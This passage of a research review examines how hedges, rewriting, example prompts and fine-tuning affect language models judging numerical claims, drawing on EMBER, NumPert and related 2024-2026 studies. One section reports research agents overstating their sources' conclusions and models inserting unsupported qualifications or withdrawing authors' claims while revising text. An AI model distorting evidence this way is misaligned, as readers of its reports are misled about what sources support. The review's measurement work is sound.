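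About a quarter of the claims in QuanTemp concern dates or periods, so these edits could noticeably affect the averages. They would lower scores on the correct versions and raise scores on the wrong ones, making every model look stricter than it is. But they can't explain the differences between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same kinds of edited dates, yet GPT-5's acceptance of correct roundings fell by less than 1 point, compared with 22 for Gemini without reasoning.

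## Hedges that express doubt or certainty

"About" changes how close a stated figure has to be to the real one, while other hedges change only how firmly the speaker is committed to it. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from a 1982 study by the linguist Ellen Prince and colleagues, who called hedges of the second kind shields. Some shields show that the speaker isn't fully committed, as in "I think his feet were blue". Others assign responsibility for the claim to someone else, as in "according to her estimates".

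Fact-checking needs a finer division because these phrases affect the truth of a claim in different ways. A shield in the narrow sense, such as "I think", lowers the speaker's commitment without changing the fact asserted. An attribution such as "reportedly" can add a second fact, that somebody said so. A modal verb such as "may" weakens the claim itself. A strengthener such as "certainly" raises the speaker's commitment and normally does not change the fact asserted.

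### One claim with four kinds of hedge

The unemployment claim is true with the official rate of 3.5% and false with 6%. Adding each kind of hedge gives these correct verdicts:

| Wording | With 3.5% | With 6% |
|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment fell to…" | true | false |
| "I think unemployment fell to…" | true | false |
| "Unemployment may have fallen to…" | true | depends on whose knowledge counts |
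| "Unemployment reportedly fell to…" | true | false about the rate, but perhaps true about the reports |
| "Unemployment certainly fell to…" | true | false |

Adding "I think" or "I'm not sure, but" to a claim doesn't change its label, whether the claim is true or false. Taken literally, "I think unemployment fell to 6%" is true if the speaker believes it. But if fact-checkers read it that way, a politician could protect any false figure by putting "I think" in front of it.

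"May" is harder. On the standard account in linguistics, which goes back to Angelika Kratzer's work in the 1970s, a sentence with "may" is about what some body of knowledge leaves open. If $p$ is the original claim and $K$ is that body of knowledge, then

$$\text{“may } p\text{” is true relative to } K \iff K \text{ does not rule out } p.$$

A true claim stays true when "may" is added, because correct information can't rule out something that happened. "Unemployment may have fallen to 3.5%" is oddly cautious when the official figure is available, but it isn't false.

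For the 6% version, the answer depends on $K$. If $K$ is the evidence in front of the fact-checker, the official rate rules out 6% and the claim is false. If $K$ is what the speaker knew before the figure came out, 6% may still have been possible, in which case the claim was true when made. If nobody can establish what the speaker knew, nobody can refute the claim on this second reading. "Perhaps" and "possibly" raise the same problem. "Probably" makes the claim stronger, since the claim is then false if the relevant knowledge makes the unhedged statement unlikely.

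An attribution can make a false claim true by turning it into a claim about what a source said. If a passage quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics as saying that unemployment fell to 3.5%, "Unemployment reportedly fell to 6%" is still correct about the reports if any newspaper printed that figure, and the passage doesn't rule that out. "According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment fell to 6%" is easier to judge, because the passage contradicts both the rate and the attribution. Naming a source can also make a true claim false. For example, a sentence that credits the 3.5% figure to a forecaster who had predicted 4% is false even though the rate is correct.

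*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking program that treats attributions as part of what a claim asserts. The program looks for wording such as "said", "announced" and "according to". When it finds some and the model has reached a definite verdict, a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. If they don't, the program can change the verdict to "not enough information". This rule suits claims about who said what, but it could be too strict when "according to officials" only introduces a figure.

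Strengtheners are simpler, but "exactly", which resembles one, removes the allowance for rounding, so "exactly 3.5%" could be false where "certainly 3.5%" is true. "It is certain that" can describe the quality of the evidence. Because the unemployment rate is estimated from a survey of households, a strict reader could accept the figure but object to "certain".

### The EMBER test of model judges

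"I think" and "certainly" shouldn't change a model's verdict on a claim, so any change they cause is an error. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (NAACL 2025) introduced the largest direct test of this, a set of questions and answers called EMBER. All the judges in the paper are models from 2024 or earlier.

The main part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4 wrote half and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the other half, and people had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers took the 20 doubtful and 20 confident phrases that language models produce most often and had GPT-4o insert them into the answers. "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain" were among the most common doubtful phrases, and "I am confident" was the most common confident one. People then checked the results and adjusted about 2% of them.

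Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and returned only "Yes" or "No". This task resembles claim verification with gold evidence, except that the evidence is a few words long and most answers aren't numerical.

The next table gives accuracy on the answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge and version date | Correct, plain | Correct, doubt added | Correct, certainty added | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, doubt added | Incorrect, certainty added |
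|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no later than 2024 | 95.0% | 47.8% | 90.1% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, no later than 2024 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.9% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, January 2024 | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, April 2024 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 92.7% | 73.7% | 91.2% | 82.1% | 88.6% | 83.3% |

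The GPT-4-turbo row is recalculated from the paper's separate results for its two sources of questions, because the main results seem to have that model's figures for correct and incorrect answers swapped. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that prefers hedged answers, but on the recalculated figures it rates answers that express doubt slightly lower, like the other models.

Hedges that expressed doubt made Llama-3-8B reject about 400 more correct answers. Accuracy on correct answers fell by only 3 points for the much larger Llama-3-70B but by 19 for GPT-4o, so size or general ability doesn't guarantee good results. When the answers came from the Bing chatbot, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct ones fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

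Phrases expressing certainty had less effect than those expressing doubt, and they didn't make these judges more lenient. Llama-3-8B accepted fewer incorrect answers when they came with a confident phrase.

The higher accuracy on incorrect answers may only reflect the models answering "No" more often. The combined score used for the edited numbers removes most of this bias, although here the correct and incorrect answers belong to different questions. When the answers expressed doubt, the combined scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo barely changed, staying at about 67 and 77. GPT-4o's score fell from 74.8 to 62.3, so it also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

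### How much of the effect comes from real shields

Some of EMBER's doubtful phrases do more than lower commitment. "Seems unlikely" comes close to denying the answer, "it is possible" and "it could be" work like "may", and another is a warning that the answer may "not be entirely accurate". Based on the shares listed in the paper, these make up about 24% of the doubtful phrases. Another 15% are "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge might mistake for a refusal to answer.

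Rejecting every answer that contained one of these phrases would explain at most about 39 of the 47 points Llama-3-8B lost. The rest must come from ordinary shields such as "I'm not sure". The doubtful cases could account for all of GPT-4o's 19-point loss, but the paper doesn't break its results down by phrase.

That explanation is less likely because people who saw the same kinds of phrases as the models were hardly affected by them. Nine people in three groups marked the same 100 answers, with each group seeing one version. Their verdicts matched the labels 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% with certainty added and 87.0% with doubt added.

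With so few answers, though, the human result is uncertain by roughly five points either way. It also pools correct and incorrect answers, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Pooling the models' results the same way gives a fall of about 26 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for GPT-4o and 1 for Llama-3-70B. People clearly differ from Llama-3-8B and probably from GPT-4o, but the study can't show that they are steadier than Llama-3-70B.

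In a second part of EMBER, the judges had to pick the correct one of two responses to each of 823 instructions. When only the correct response expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. When Llama-3-70B compared ordinary responses by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time once GPT-4o's contained expressions of doubt. Preferring the more confident of two correct responses is defensible, but the same preference leads to errors when only the doubtful response is correct.

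Asking Llama-3-70B to reason step by step roughly halved the penalty for doubt in the pairwise task. The paper concludes that reasoning improved robustness, but it reduced robustness in the question task, where adding doubt lowered accuracy on correct GPT-4 answers by 13.6 points with reasoning and 3 points without. Warning the model that such phrases "may be deceiving" didn't help in that task either, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

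The penalty may arise because doubt is often a useful clue that an answer is wrong when a model has no other evidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups two models' answers by the hedges they contain. When a Qwen model wrote "not sure" or "possibly", it was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% when it expressed confidence. The figures for a Llama model were 30.0% and 70.9% (both models date from October 2026 or earlier). A judge model that has learned this pattern may rate any hedged answer lower, even when it has the reference answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in EMBER.

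Hedges are also an unreliable clue across subjects, because a word like "probably" may go with different levels of confidence in different subjects. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated models' confidence from how consistently they repeated an answer. They then used the average confidence behind each phrase to predict confidence in new answers. For GPT-5 (no later than 2026), the predictions were off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 within a set of questions, and by 0.26 across different sets.

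No published study appears to have repeated EMBER on models from 2025 or 2026. EMBER's figures are evidence that the error exists and can be large, but the strongest current models may behave quite differently.

### Whether newer models discount hedged statements

More recent experiments show that models still respond to hedges, though in tasks where doing so can be reasonable. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) asked five models to decide whether a person called Alice could have access to files. A stored note said that she was an administrator, although she was only allowed to view the files. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B.

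When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of her requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none, Llama granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen each granted 40%. When it used the phrase "a user thinks", all five models granted none.

"A user states" had much less effect. Four models still granted about 80% of requests, and Haiku granted 47%. Most of the models also treated "reportedly" like a flat statement, although four of them granted no requests with "rumor has it". Both phrases pass on what somebody else has said, so the models seem to respond more to how doubtful a phrase sounds than to whether the information is second-hand.

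Discounting "probably" is sensible in this task, because the note is the only information available and a mistake gives someone access they shouldn't have. A fact-checking model with gold evidence doesn't have that reason to discount it. In another of Kwon's tests, three of the models could consult a reliable directory that gave Alice's true role, and all three decided every request correctly. This setup is closer to claim verification, and the result suggests that models can rely on evidence over wording. But the test didn't compare "probably" with a flat statement when the directory was available, so it doesn't show that hedges stop mattering once models have evidence.

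Models can also respond to the strength of claims in much longer texts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, it rated the discussion sections lower, on average, than the abstracts and conclusions. This shows that the model distinguishes levels of strength, but Thelwall didn't compare its ratings with people's, so the study doesn't show whether they are correct.

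Models don't always penalise caution. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs from scientific papers after a GPT model had revised them to meet a reviewer's likely concerns. The scores fell when the researchers removed only the added qualifications. A hedge like "The results do not establish the cause" differs from "I'm not sure" because it states a limit on what the evidence supports. Still, a model's reaction to caution evidently depends on the task, so we can't assume that EMBER's penalty applies to political claims.

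### Hedges lost and added in rewriting

A hedge can affect a verdict only if it reaches the model. Many systems summarise or rewrite text before using it, which may remove the hedge. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of a memory system that receives the sentence "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a dated statement that she has become an administrator. In *Manufactured Confidence*, two commercial memory products recorded hedged remarks as firm facts in all ten test cases. A third, which stored the original words, did so in none.

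How often this happens depends on the material. In Kwon's hand-labelled sample, lost hedges or attributions accounted for 55% of the faulty memories made from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those made from business email.

In claim verification, the harm from dropping a hedge depends on which hedge it is. Dropping "I think" doesn't change the correct verdict. Dropping "may" turns "unemployment may have fallen to 6%" into a false statement, so a model that rejects the shortened version has judged a claim nobody made. Dropping "according to the forecaster" removes the attribution, which a checker might need to verify.

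Research agents can also overstate the evidence they prepare. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined reports from seven systems that read many documents and write up the findings. They used a language model to compare each report's main conclusions with the documents the report cited. On each of four sets of questions, every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions enough to be materially misleading. Gemini Deep Research did so for 85% to 93%. A claim that matches such a report may therefore still go beyond the original sources.

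Rewriting can also add doubt. Liao and colleagues asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra (no later than 2026) added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also explicitly withdrew 7.9% of the authors' claims. When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the twelve models they tested added such qualifications.

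Finding these changes automatically is difficult because people can express doubt in many ways. Kwon tested word lists on sentences that other researchers had annotated. The list for negation found 94% of cases, but the lists for hedges and attributions found only 66% and 49%. On a smaller sample, a language model asked about each sentence found 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, while the lists found 62% and 45%. Paige and colleagues point out that context also matters, since "I think it's a little odd" is often hedged but might not be when it answers the question "So what do you think?"

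### Hedge words as clues to the label

If hedges are more common in true statements than in false ones, or the reverse, a model can score above chance without knowing the facts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for such an imbalance in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. They used the version that pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer.

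A simple statistical classifier trained on six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, correctly classified answers as true or false 68.9% of the time. It never saw the questions, and guessing would give 50%.

In TruthfulQA, hedging is a clue that an answer is true, but a weak one compared with negation. Hedge words were more than twice as frequent in true answers (0.005 per word) as in false ones (0.002), but they were rare in both. Answers were about nine words long, so there was roughly one hedge for every 21 true answers and one for every 58 false ones. Removing the hedging feature lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.9 points, while removing the number of negative words lowered it by 6.4. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones.

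Namjoo and colleagues also built a set of 131 pairs in which these clues favoured the false answer. The false answers opened with a negative word and contained one hedge, while the true answers were short, direct statements. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time after training on the original TruthfulQA, and 45.0% of the time after training on a cleaned subset of 476 pairs.

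That set reverses negation, length and hedging together, so it doesn't show how much harm hedging does alone. Such edits can also easily change a statement's meaning. A model that checked 111 of the pairs flagged 40 because the rewritten false answer might no longer mean the same as its plain version. The researchers kept these pairs and verified every label themselves. Their check supports the true and false labels, but not the assumption that only the style changed.

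Anyone adding hedges to fact-checking claims could accidentally create the same clue. If a training set put "I think" mainly in false claims, a fine-tuned model could learn to reject claims containing that phrase, regardless of the figures in them. Adding each phrase equally often to true and false claims would prevent this.

### A test for numerical claims

No published study seems to have added shields or modal verbs to numerical claims while keeping the evidence the same. EMBER comes closest, but its judges compared answers with short references, and few of those answers depend on a quantity. A proper test would show whether a hedge changes the verdict and whether it makes the model compare the numbers less carefully.

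The simplest design starts with true claims and their gold evidence. Each claim appears with its correct number and with a clearly wrong one. Both versions appear once without a hedge and once each with "I think", "certainly", "reportedly" and "may", which gives ten versions of every claim. The wrong number should be far enough from the correct one that rounding can't explain the difference. If the claim contains "more than" or "up to", the number should change in the direction that makes the claim false.

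For "I think" and "certainly", the right verdict depends only on the number, so the results are easy to interpret:

- If "I think" reduces acceptance of correct and wrong numbers by the same amount, the model has become harsher, but it still distinguishes the two equally well.
- If acceptance of correct numbers falls further, the gap between them narrows and the hedge has interfered with the comparison.
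- If the verdicts don't change at all, the model may be reading the hedge properly or ignoring it, and the versions with "may" and "reportedly" can help to tell which.

Testing claims that contain "may" or "reportedly" requires clearer instructions than a choice between "true" and "false". The prompt would have to specify whether to judge the underlying fact or the whole sentence, and whose knowledge "may" refers to. It should also offer a "cannot tell" option. For attributions, the evidence must include who reported the figure, so that the test can pair the figure with both the right source and a wrong one.

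It would be better to test several phrases of each kind, since "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" may have very different effects. Researchers should also run the plain claims through the model more than once. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both released by August 2026), changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Those tasks involved harmful content and other matters of judgement, and the researchers chose items likely to cause uncertainty, so the rate for numerical claims could be lower. But without repeated runs, it would be hard to tell whether a 3% flip rate after adding "I think" came from the hedge or from ordinary variation.

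Detecting small effects also takes more claims than the existing tests contain. Suppose a hedge changes 5% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. A paired test would then need about 600 true claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. QuanTemp as a whole contains enough true claims for that.

People should judge the "may" and "reportedly" versions before any model does. If they still disagree about a sentence after reading the instructions, the researchers should report that sentence separately, because a model's answer to it can't fairly count as right or wrong.

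## Prompting and fine-tuning with edited claims

Most of the models tested on edited numbers received only instructions. Researchers can also give a model edited claims with the correct verdicts, either by putting a few in the prompt or by training the model on thousands.

### A prompt with six false examples

In NumPert, Aarnes and Setty tried a prompt that warns the model that the numbers in the evidence may not match the claim. It then gives one short example of each edit, and the verdict is "false" every time:

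| Edit | Claim in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | The Eiffel Tower is three hundred and fifty-one metres tall | 330 metres |
| Minus sign | US inflation at the end of 2024 was -2.9% | 2.9% |
| Range | Japan's birth rate in 2023 was between 2 and 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Rounding with "about" | Canada had about 45 million people in 2023 | 40.5 million |
| Random number | Saturn has 789 moons | 274 |
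| Hidden digits | Wembley Stadium seats ###### | 90,000 |

Qwen3-32B (no later than November 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) each received this prompt with and without written-out reasoning. Qwen3-32B without reasoning changed the most. Its accuracy rose from 16.43% to 67.61% on hidden digits and from 43.14% to 76.47% on minus signs. But the share of correct roundings it accepted fell from 73.53% to 58.82%, and the share of correct ranges fell from 62.23% to 44.41%.

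The combined score shows whether a model became better at telling right numbers from wrong ones or just answered "false" more often. The table lists this score without examples and with the six examples.

| Model | Number words | Roundings | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 44.7 → 46.5 | 51.8 → 48.2 | 42.6 → 33.8 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.3 → 67.7 | 68.8 → 57.4 | 65.9 → 61.6 |
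| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 63.4 → 66.7 | 56.0 → 57.1 | 37.0 → 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 54.4 → 50.2 | 57.1 → 49.4 | 52.1 → 45.8 |

The score fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, so the examples mostly made the models reject more claims without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. The main exception is Gemini without reasoning, which accepted more of the correct ranges than before, even though the only range in the prompt was false.

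Qwen3-32B gained 51 points on claims with hidden digits, probably because the Wembley example showed it that Aarnes and Setty count a claim with a missing number as false. Harsher judgement in general doesn't explain the gain, because the model's acceptance of claims whose numbers were replaced with words of the same value fell by only 13 points. Gemini without reasoning had the same example and improved by only 3 points.

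The examples also shortened some of the reasoning. On the Medicaid claim about 34,000 veterans, Qwen3-32B wrote around 200 tokens instead of nearly 7,000 and answered correctly. In some hidden-digit cases, though, a model answered "false" for an unrelated reason, such as a small supposed discrepancy in the evidence.

### Why false examples lead to more "false" verdicts

Language models tend to repeat the answers they see in a prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that GPT-3 favoured the answer that appeared most often among the examples, as well as answers near the end of the prompt. When all six examples are false, both tendencies make the model more likely to answer "false".

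Liu (2026) measured an extreme form of this in *In-Context Fixation*. Models had to label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after seeing eight labelled examples. With balanced examples, the base version of Qwen3-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, labelled 86% of the dogs correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", it got none right. When seven were labelled "cat" and one "dog", it got 42% right.

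NumPert's models moved towards "false" but did not collapse in this way. They are larger and trained to follow instructions, and their prompt includes both possible answers. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned models depended less on the majority label in a sentiment task. Liu also found a smaller effect in one instruction-tuned model when the prompt used its normal chat format.

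An unbalanced set of examples doesn't always have this effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B mark answers to questions about videos. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 86.0% when given three "yes" examples and one "no", and 58.0%, close to the human rate, when given one "yes" and three "no". They suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes", so the "no" examples only cancelled that out. They also tried prompts with a single example, sometimes labelled "no", but not prompts with several examples all labelled "no", which would be the equivalent of NumPert's prompt.

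The content of NumPert's examples may matter as much as their labels. The Eiffel Tower figure is only 6% too high, which could lead a model to label claims false over small differences. The opening warning also suggests that something is wrong with the numbers. A prompt could separate these influences by pairing each false example with a true one of the same form, such as "three hundred and thirty metres" or "about 40 million people". Aarnes and Setty did not try this.

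### Prompts with one true and one false example

Aarnes and Setty also tested all their models with a more ordinary prompt containing two unedited claims, one true and one false. This prompt made models without written-out reasoning worse at catching changed number words. Scores fell from 68.54% to 46.48% for Llama 3.3-70B (no later than November 2025), from 56.34% to 37.09% for DeepSeek-R1-32B (same date), and from 83.57% to 70.89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025). The scores of the five models that wrote out their reasoning changed by at most 2.4 points.

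Llama's greater tendency to answer "true" explains only part of this. Its combined score on number words fell from 54.9 to 36.6, so it also became worse at distinguishing the two versions of each claim.

The choice of examples could be responsible. The false example is Bernie Sanders's claim that 36,000 people a year would die if Republicans repealed the Affordable Care Act, and its evidence includes the same figure. The true example is a claim that a pension fund holds a quarter of a billion dollars and needs $1.2 billion, which would make it about 21% funded. Its evidence, at least in the shortened form that Aarnes and Setty print, gives 31.4%. Together, the examples suggest that a claim can be false when its number matches the evidence and true when it doesn't. That is reasonable for political claims but unhelpful for this test. Nobody has checked whether other examples would have worked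 better.

The two examples helped Gemini without reasoning judge ranges. It accepted 70.74% of correct ranges, up from 43.92%, and its combined score rose from 37.0 to 56.4.

In their 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty gave Qwen3-8B (no later than October 2026) similar prompts. With two examples, its average on label-changing edits rose from 62.80% to 66.10%, while its acceptance of label-preserving edits fell from 84.92% to 79.31%. The clearest benefit was in formatting, with the share of unreadable answers on label-changing edits falling from 17.9% to 2.4%.

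Another version of the all-false prompt, in which each example explains why the numbers don't match, seems to have improved Qwen3-8B's judgement of number words but worsened its judgement of approximations. With the lenient script that recovers most unreadable answers, the model caught 85.92% of changed number words, up from 69.59% without examples, but accepted only 59.56% of correct roundings, down from 80.51%.

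### How the fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned the four smaller Qwen3 models, which have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

1. They took the claims in QuanTemp's training set, 931 true and 2,434 false, and edited them with the same six kinds of edit. All versions of a claim stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, so no model was tested on a claim it had trained on.
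2. They mixed original and edited claims in equal numbers. There are 22,180 edited claims and only 3,365 originals, and the paper puts the training set at 17,258 records, so an equal mix would use each original two or three times. The paper doesn't explain how they reached the balance.
3. They compressed the model's existing weights to 4 bits each and froze them.
4. They added a pair of small matrices beside each large weight matrix in the model's main layers. Only these matrices and the final layer that gives the verdict change during training. The method is called QLoRA.
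5. They showed the model each claim with its evidence, compared its verdict with the label, and adjusted the small matrices to reduce the error. They went through the training data twice.

If $W$ is one of the frozen matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows and $k$ columns. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000 adjustable values, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

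The error measure is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log\hat{y}_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's probability that the claim is true. For a false claim, a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

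Aarnes and Setty also tried soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns 20 lists of numbers to put in front of the input. Trained this way on all the edits, Qwen3-8B caught 35.80% of label-changing edits, fewer than with no training. They used the settings they had chosen for QLoRA, so this result may understate what soft prompt tuning can do.

### Training on original claims only

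After fine-tuning with QLoRA on data without edited claims, Qwen3-8B correctly judged 95.83% of the original true claims and 96.75% of the original false ones. But it caught only 89 of the 1,029 label-changing edits (8.65%). Even when a random number had replaced the real one, it answered "true" 87.5% of the time.

The fine-tuned model also accepted 95.78% of label-preserving edits, so its verdict on an originally true claim barely depended on the number. Its combined score for number words was 3.2, compared with 57.0 for the untuned model, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the number completely. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy on real claims but left the model barely comparing quantities.

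The model Aarnes and Setty trained probably learned to recognise the journalist's opinion. Its evidence comes from fact-checking articles, and without edited claims each article in the training data is paired with only one verdict, so a model can do well by judging whether the article sounds approving or critical. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model learned to confirm a claim's wording, but that can't be the full explanation. A model that confirmed every claim resembling its evidence would also accept many false claims, and this one rejected nearly all of them. Running the model on the evidence without the claim would show how much it relies on the article's tone.

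### Training on all the edits

Adding edited claims to the training data removes the shortcut for claims that were originally true, because the same article appears with both true and false versions. After this training, Qwen3-8B caught 97.67% of label-changing edits and accepted 91.38% of label-preserving ones. It was 93.18% accurate on original true claims, slightly lower than when trained on original claims alone. Its combined score for number words rose to 87.5, compared with 67.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro (no later than October 2026).

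The results depend on the size of the model, and on whether the average includes the two edits with doubtful labels:

| Model | Label-preserving edits accepted | Label-changing edits caught, all six | Without hidden digits or minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on all edits | 86.6% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on all edits | 90.1% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on all edits | 90.1% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
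| Qwen3-8B, trained on all edits | 91.4% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, instructions only | 80.3% | 74.0% | 90.3% |

The 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro is the published average. Weighting its scores by the number of claims with each edit gives 72.3%.

Aarnes and Setty emphasise that even the 0.6-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5.4 Pro on label-changing edits. Its lead comes entirely from hidden digits and minus signs, where the model learns the labelling rule in training. On the other four edits, GPT-5.4 Pro catches more wrong numbers than either of the two smallest models. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models still beat it there by more than 6 points and also accept more correct claims.

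The 98.7% in Aarnes and Setty's abstract is the result for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on edited claims. That version also accepted 94.49% of label-preserving edits, 17 more claims out of 545 than the version trained on a mixture of original and edited claims. Aarnes and Setty infer that the original claims, not the edited ones, make a model reject correct claims. The gap was similar when they repeated the comparison without compressing the weights. But the version trained only on original claims accepted 95.78%, so original claims don't have this effect by themselves.

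### What each edit teaches

To find out what the model learns from each edit, Aarnes and Setty trained some versions of Qwen3-8B on one kind of edit each and others on all kinds but one. The training data for every version also included original claims. The first four score columns show how well the models reject wrong claims, and the last two show how well they accept correct ones.

| Edits used in training | Changed number words | Wrong range | Random number | Hidden digits | Correct "about" | Correct range |
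|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 96.30% | 95.79% | 99.54% | 100.00% | 89.21% | 93.16% |
| Random numbers only | 76.85% | 93.68% | 97.69% | 58.80% | 58.27% | 18.42% |
| Number words only | 97.22% | 95.79% | 96.76% | 21.76% | 71.94% | 34.21% |
| "About" only | 31.48% | 83.16% | 90.74% | 28.24% | 93.53% | 82.11% |
| Ranges only | 41.20% | 97.37% | 80.09% | 10.19% | 95.68% | 95.26% |
| Hidden digits only | 17.59% | 26.32% | 39.35% | 100.00% | 94.96% | 90.53% |
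| All but hidden digits | 95.83% | 96.84% | 97.22% | 13.43% | 93.53% | 95.79% |
| All but "about" | 97.69% | 96.84% | 99.54% | 100.00% | 53.96% | 93.16% |
| All but ranges | 93.06% | 95.26% | 97.69% | 99.54% | 96.40% | 65.79% |
| All but number words | 62.04% | 95.79% | 98.61% | 100.00% | 95.68% | 95.26% |

The model trained only on random numbers caught 97.69% of them but accepted just 18.42% of correct ranges. Aarnes and Setty describe what it learned as a general distrust of numbers, but its results on number words better fit a more specific rule of rejecting any value that doesn't appear in the evidence. It accepted 94.91% of claims with the right value in words and rejected 76.85% of those with a changed value, although all the altered numbers in its training were in digits. Such a rule works across digits and words but fails on ranges, whose endpoints seldom appear in the evidence.

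Training only on "about" or only on ranges had nearly the opposite effect, producing models that accepted most approximations but missed well over half of the changed number words. Both kinds of training include inexact figures labelled true, and the wrong roundings are usually far from the real value, so the models may have learned to tolerate any difference that isn't large.

The version trained on everything except the "about" examples caught 97.84% of wrong roundings but accepted only 53.96% of correct ones. In their conclusion, Aarnes and Setty call the rounding examples redundant, though they also report this drop in accepting correct roundings. The examples are redundant only for catching wrong figures, and a newsroom's program trained without them would reject nearly half of accurate approximations.

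Hidden digits behave differently from the other edits. A model trained on the other five caught 97.22% of random numbers but only 13.43% of hidden ones, which is hard to explain if both test the same skill. The gap is consistent with the view that calling a claim with a missing number "false" is only a convention, which a model has to learn from examples. Training transferred better to minus signs, as a model trained without any still caught 67.31% of them (35 of 52).

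Earlier work on other tasks also found that training on one kind of edit prepares models poorly for another. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If all the edits in training change verbs, they argue, a model can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two" to "three". A model trained on edits that insert words scored 66.31% on edits to number and quantity words, while one trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.36%.

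### Did the models learn to compare numbers?

High scores after training don't prove that a model compares quantities. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained two small language models on examples from a numerical reasoning test that the models had done badly on. One caught up completely after 100 examples and the other after 750. But three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the test. For instance, 35% of its examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label.

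The edited QuanTemp claims may contain similar clues. Claims with hidden digits are always labelled false. Random replacement turns round numbers into ones such as 423,823, and raising a round number by 10% often makes it less round. Aarnes and Setty do not report results for a classifier that sees only the claims and no evidence, which would show how well such clues predict the labels.

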